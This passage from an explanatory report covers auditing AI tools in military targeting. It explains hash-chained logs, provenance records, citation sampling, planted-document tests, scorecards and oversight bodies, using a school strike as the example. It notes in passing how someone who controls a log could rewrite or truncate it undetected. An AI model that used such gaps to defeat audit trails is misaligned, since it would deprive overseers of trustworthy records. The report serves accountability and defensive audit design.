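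Every event has the same basic fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model and deployment. Human decisions go into the same sequence as technical events. An approval includes the approver's name and reasons. A waiver records a departure from the normal controls, such as bypassing the warnings at Minab, and any limits on its scope or duration.

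By default, the researchers' small working version saves little of what users and models write. To protect privacy, its monitoring component records a digital fingerprint of each request and answer, with an optional short preview. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved answer is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a lost answer from it. Targeting would require storing the full text of the request, the retrieved passages and the answer separately, with tighter access.

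### How linked hashes reveal tampering

The fingerprint is called a hash. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different string. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function called SHA-256 and link each entry to the one before it:

Hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 42 lists the documents the search returned for Building 14, and entry 43 contains the model's answer. After a strike, someone adds the 2019 note to entry 42 so that the officer appears to have seen it. The hash of entry 42 changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 43. A checking program recalculates the hashes from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

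Someone who controls the whole log could still change entry 42 and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that passes the check. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or registering the log with an outside timestamping service. A military version could send the latest hash to the inspector general every hour. The inspector general would learn nothing about the classified entries, but could later prove that somebody had rewritten them.

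Hashes cannot reveal events that the software never logged or entries that were false when made. Auditors therefore also need to compare the log with other records, for example by checking that every strike nomination has a matching log entry.

### One question as a provenance record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for recording provenance in 2013, called PROV. It describes a history using entities such as documents, activities such as searches, and agents, which are the people, organisations or software responsible. Named links connect them. If the search missed the 2019 note, the record of the officer's question might look like this:

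| Item | Type | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Question: "What is Building 14?" | Entity | Attributed to the officer |
| Search | Activity | Used the question and that day's document index |
| Results: 2012 record and recent intercept | Entity | Generated by the search |
| Model run | Activity | Used the question and the results; associated with the model and its version |
| Answer: "Building 14 is a barracks." | Entity | Generated by the model run |
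| Target folder entry | Entity | Derived from the answer; attributed to the officer |
| Approval | Activity | Used the folder entry; associated with the commander |

An investigator can follow the links back from the approval to the search results and see that the results did not include the note. Staff who correct the 2012 record can follow the links forward to find every answer and folder that may also need correcting.

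PROV also has separate terms for what a model received and where its answer came from. The software can record with certainty that the model run "used" the 2012 record, but not that the answer was "derived from" it, because models sometimes answer from their training and cite a document that happens to agree. The log should therefore not record every citation as a "derived from" link.

### What a log cannot record

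A log can show that a document was open on an officer's screen for 40 seconds, but not that the officer read or believed it. Viewing times are most useful for showing that a document was not read in full. An officer can't read a twenty-page assessment in three seconds, but may leave one open for an hour without reading it.

Ojewale and colleagues add that a log records the order of events but doesn't establish that one caused another. An officer who asked the model about Building 14 and then nominated it may already have decided to do so after talking to a colleague. Conversations are easily lost, as happened with the doubt an intelligence officer raised by telephone before the Belgrade strike. Investigators still have to interview people, and they can check what people remember against the log.

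A written reason for dismissing the note would be better evidence than a click, because the officer would have to write it before knowing the result of the strike. But officers may write reasons to satisfy the auditors, and a hundred identical ones would suggest that nobody was thinking about them.

### Checking a random sample

To audit citations, an auditor draws a random sample, opens each source and judges whether it supports the statement. If all 300 citations in a sample pass, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of all citations are faulty. If 1 percent were faulty, the chance of all 300 passing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and a higher error rate would make it smaller.

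The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* checks with no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 30 clean checks lower the limit only to about 10 percent. With 300 checks, the limit is about 1 percent if none fail, 1.6 percent if one fails, and 2.6 percent if three fail.

The sample size an audit needs hardly depends on the number of answers in the system, provided that number is much larger than the sample. This helps in auditing Maven Smart System, which has over 100,000 users according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). But the sample has to come from the answers that matter. If one answer in 100 contributes to a strike nomination, a general sample of 300 will contain about three of those. Auditors should draw a separate sample from the answers that contribute to strike nominations, and take only one citation from each answer,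 because errors within an answer tend to occur together.

At the limit of 1 percent per citation, about 5 percent of answers with five citations would contain at least one fault, if faults are independent. The 1 percent limit also holds only if the checkers notice every fault. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 2 percent. An agency can measure how many they miss by mixing known faulty citations into the sample.

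None of these checks detects an omitted document, so a cleared analyst also has to take a sample of finished answers and search independently for contrary evidence, including in places the software does not cover. At ten minutes each, checking 300 citations takes 50 hours. Searching afresh for 300 answers could easily take several times as long, so an agency might do it only for strike nominations. The agency would also have to repeat both audits whenever it replaced the model or the search software, because a clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

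### Planting old records and contradicting notes

A planted test measures omissions directly, because the auditors know which document should appear. The procedure could work as follows:

1. Make a separate copy of the document store, so that no invented record can reach a real target list.
2. Choose sites whose use is known, and give each an outdated record and a newer note that contradicts it. Write some of the notes with map coordinates instead of building names, and put some in a less used database.
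3. Leave other sites without a contradiction, to measure false alarms.
4. Have staff who do not know which documents are planted prepare nominations under normal time limits.
5. Count how many notes survive each step up to the person who approves the strike.

The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Planted notes remaining, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| In the document store | 100 |
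| Returned by the search | 70 |
| Mentioned in the model's answer | 56 |
| Included in the officer's nomination | 28 |
| In front of the commander | 21 |

The officers lost half of the notes they received, a larger proportion than at any other step. If the later steps stayed the same, a perfect search would raise the final number only from 21 to 30. Without the intermediate counts, the agency might have spent its whole budget improving the search.

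*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) used a related method with 23 serving analysts from the Department of Homeland Security. The analysts had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city. Their documents included "red herrings" that together suggested several plausible but wrong causes. Four researchers then compared each analyst's 250-word report with the true answer. The study used the red herrings to keep the analysts engaged, but an agency could use the same set-up to track how far the content of each misleading document carried through to the final report.

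Even if all 30 planted notes reach the commander, the rule of three means the system could still lose up to about 10 percent of such notes. The planted notes also have to resemble real contradictions, such as the evidence at Minab, which was an analyst's entry in an unconnected tool. A note headed "WARNING: SCHOOL" would test very little. People who know they are in an exercise may search more carefully than usual, so the result is probably a best case.

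### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

An agency can also judge an AI system by the standards it applies to analysts. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST, came out of a 2019 exchange between American officials and private experts. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) describes how MAST rates a system on each of the nine standards of Directive 203. The ratings are 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) and 3 (excellent), and the criteria come from a form that the Department of Homeland Security uses to evaluate human analysis.

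A summarising tool could score "good" on separating information from judgement if it listed the number of reports behind a summary, linked to them and explained the assumptions behind its data and model. It would score poorly on alternatives if it offered only one summary when the material was noisy or incomplete. The original answer, "Building 14 is a barracks", would presumably score 0 on sourcing, uncertainty and alternatives.

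Adding up the ratings can hide a serious weakness. A tool rated 3 on eight standards and 0 on sourcing would score 24 out of 27, or 89 percent, even though no one could trace its answers. Agencies should set a minimum rating for each standard that matters to the decision.

Salehi and colleagues tested whether MAST ratings predict trust and performance. They built two versions of a summarising tool for the intelligence analysts. One had features meant to score well on MAST, such as access to the original documents, and the other was plainer. They also built two such versions of face-comparison software, which 146 airport security officers used to check identities. Participants rated the tools from 1 to 4 on each of nine items, so totals run from 9 to 36.

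| | Richer version | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts: total MAST rating | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Analysts: score for their report | 2.82 | 3.33 |
| Airport officers: total MAST rating | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Airport officers: correct decisions | 77% | 75% |

People who gave the tools higher MAST ratings also trusted them more. Among the analysts, the ratings accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in trust. But neither difference in performance was statistically significant, and the analysts with the richer tool wrote slightly worse reports on average. With only 23 analysts, the study could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

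The airport officers also rated the richer version higher for accuracy, 2.82 against 2.42, although both versions made similar errors, apparently because of how the software presented its results. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a paper on designing tools with the scorecard, gives another reason for caution. In an early trial, 43 online participants rated mock-ups, and the version designed to score well did so on eight of the nine standards. Yet the designers had to rework the tool because advisers and pilot participants thought it could not become a credible prototype to test with real analysts.

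MAST is therefore useful as a list of features to ask for, such as links to the original reports. A high rating is not evidence that analysts will reach better conclusions, and it could do harm if it leads them to trust a faulty tool. An agency should run planted tests on a system before buying it because of its MAST rating.

ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the Pentagon and ODNI have asked companies for software that can test any supplier's AI reproducibly against the government's own criteria. Such software could run citation checks and planted tests on each new model before staff use it.

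### Replaying a question

After a mistake, an investigator may want to ask the model the same question again. Air University notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs, so a single rerun shows very little. If the agency still has the same model, settings and documents, the investigator can run the question many times and see how often the original answer comes up.

Suppose that the model calls Building 14 a barracks in 28 of 30 runs. This combination of question, documents and model then usually produces the error, and other officers have probably received similar answers. If the model does so in only one run of 30, the officer was unlucky, but the system can still make the error. Thirty runs give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way for a result of 50 percent. If the original answer never appears in 300 runs, the investigator should suspect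 that the log is missing something, such as an earlier message in the conversation.

Once the agency has replaced the model, a replay tests only the new one. It can show whether the current system would repeat the mistake, which matters to officers still using it, but not why the old model made it. The investigator can usually replay the other parts of the system more exactly. An ordinary search program or ranking formula gives the same results each time if the agency has kept the program and a copy of the document index from that day. For Building 14, such a replay could be enough to explain why the search missed the 2019 note.

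### Keeping requests and answers

The clearest public American rule on saving prompts is the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), a memorandum from the Army's chief information officer circulated that August. It requires the owners of AI systems to capture prompts and generated content, along with the revisions and feedback in between. Owners must then decide which parts are official records, document their reasons and apply the Army's retention schedules. The memorandum warns that people could use AI to evade record-keeping rules on a large scale.

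The memorandum sets no retention period of its own and leaves much to the system owner. An owner might classify "What is Building 14?" as a routine enquiry with no lasting value, even though the answer later went into a target folder. The memorandum does not specifically mention the documents that a search retrieves for the model. "Input" could cover them, but an owner who saved only the officer's question might think that was enough. The guidance applies to Army organisations, so a joint headquarters such as Central Command would have to rely on the Pentagon's general records rules or write its own.

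The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request prompts and answers that count as government records. Most of those about a strike will be classified, which usually exempts them from release.

Agencies have to keep records for longer than an investigation takes. Directive 206 sets a one-year minimum for keeping sources that can change, so an agency could delete a record from the first day of the Iran war at the end of February 2027. In December 2026, the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry into Minab. It would be safer to keep everything that informed a strike for as long as the strike's own file, and to suspend all deletion when someone alleges civilian harm.

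Storage space is not a serious obstacle to keeping these records. If 100,000 people each asked 20 questions a day, and each question with its retrieved passages and answer took up 100 kilobytes, the total would be 200 gigabytes a day, or 73 terabytes a year. A few large hard drives could hold that, although secure storage with backups costs more. A bigger concern is that the records would be very valuable to a spy, so access to them also needs to be logged.

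### Inspectors general and test offices

The Pentagon's inspector general has broad legal access to the department's records, including classified ones. But under the Inspector General Act, the defense secretary can block an audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if blocking it is necessary for national security. The secretary must then inform Congress.

The DoD Inspector General opened several relevant evaluations in 2026. *Project Announcements* (2026) lists one from May on how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, runs its targeting cycle. In June the office announced a follow-up on earlier AI recommendations in a notice sent to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, among others (*Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). In July it announced an evaluation of intelligence analytic tradecraft (DoD Inspector General, 2026).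 Any of these could include a sample of AI answers and their sources.

Inspectors can recommend changes but not order them. In May the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, and might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance, so that recommendation remained unresolved. Just Security also points to doubts about the office's independence. The administration suddenly dismissed the previous inspector general and took nearly a year to install a successor, whose earlier ties to the administration raised concern.

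The Pentagon's operational test office independently checks whether weapons work before troops receive them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts there in May 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They also had less of the secure workspace needed for classified work. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) says authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The positions listed in GAO's table add up to 89 before the cuts, 30 just afterwards and 45 in January 2026.

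The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes using a fast-track route to the field. Software that changes every few months would suit that route, so the office could be failing to oversee the systems that most need repeated testing.

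Another small team oversees the responsible use of AI across the department. By February 2026 it had filled three of its 10 authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That month the department reported 378 uses of AI, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recorded in October. That is 126 uses for each member of staff, and one use could be a platform like Maven, which has a hundred thousand users.

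### Civilian-harm staff

Specialists in civilian harm would be well placed to notice a school on a target list, but the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). Officials told Turse that the nine may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

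The Pentagon also ended funding for a database of civilian-harm reports that was on track to begin operating in October 2025. In May 2026 the American commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the military could have used the database for this.

The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant could help nine people search more reports, but its answers, like the targeting software's, need sources, dates and logs. Otherwise the investigators could repeat the error they are trying to find, for example by relying on the same outdated record.

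*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that criticism might lead to a partial restoration of the capacity.

### Congress, suppliers and allies

Congress can demand documents, hold hearings and withhold money. The Senate's inquiry into the Iraq estimate showed that its staff can trace a judgement thoroughly when they receive the underlying reports. Without documents, members can do little more than question and accuse officials. At one hearing, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Congress can also ask GAO to investigate, and both of GAO's 2026 reviews began with requests in Senate committee reports. For targeting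 software, Congress could require the Pentagon to submit the results of planted tests each year, which would not reveal any real target.

Suppliers see much less. Anthropic, for example, could not read military users' prompts. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations exchange signed references instead of full records. A developer could sign a statement identifying the exact model version it delivered, and the military could link that statement to its own log of questions and answers. The developer could then help investigate an error in that version if the military gave it a cleaned-up example of the error.

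Allies depend on American information but have no general right to inspect American systems. They also have fewer opportunities than before to discuss the subject. In September 2026 a group of countries met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war, but the United States, which had helped found the group, sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). An ally does have some leverage when it supplies intelligence. It could share a report on the condition that the Americans log every AI answer that uses it, and ask to see those log entries if a strike goes wrong.
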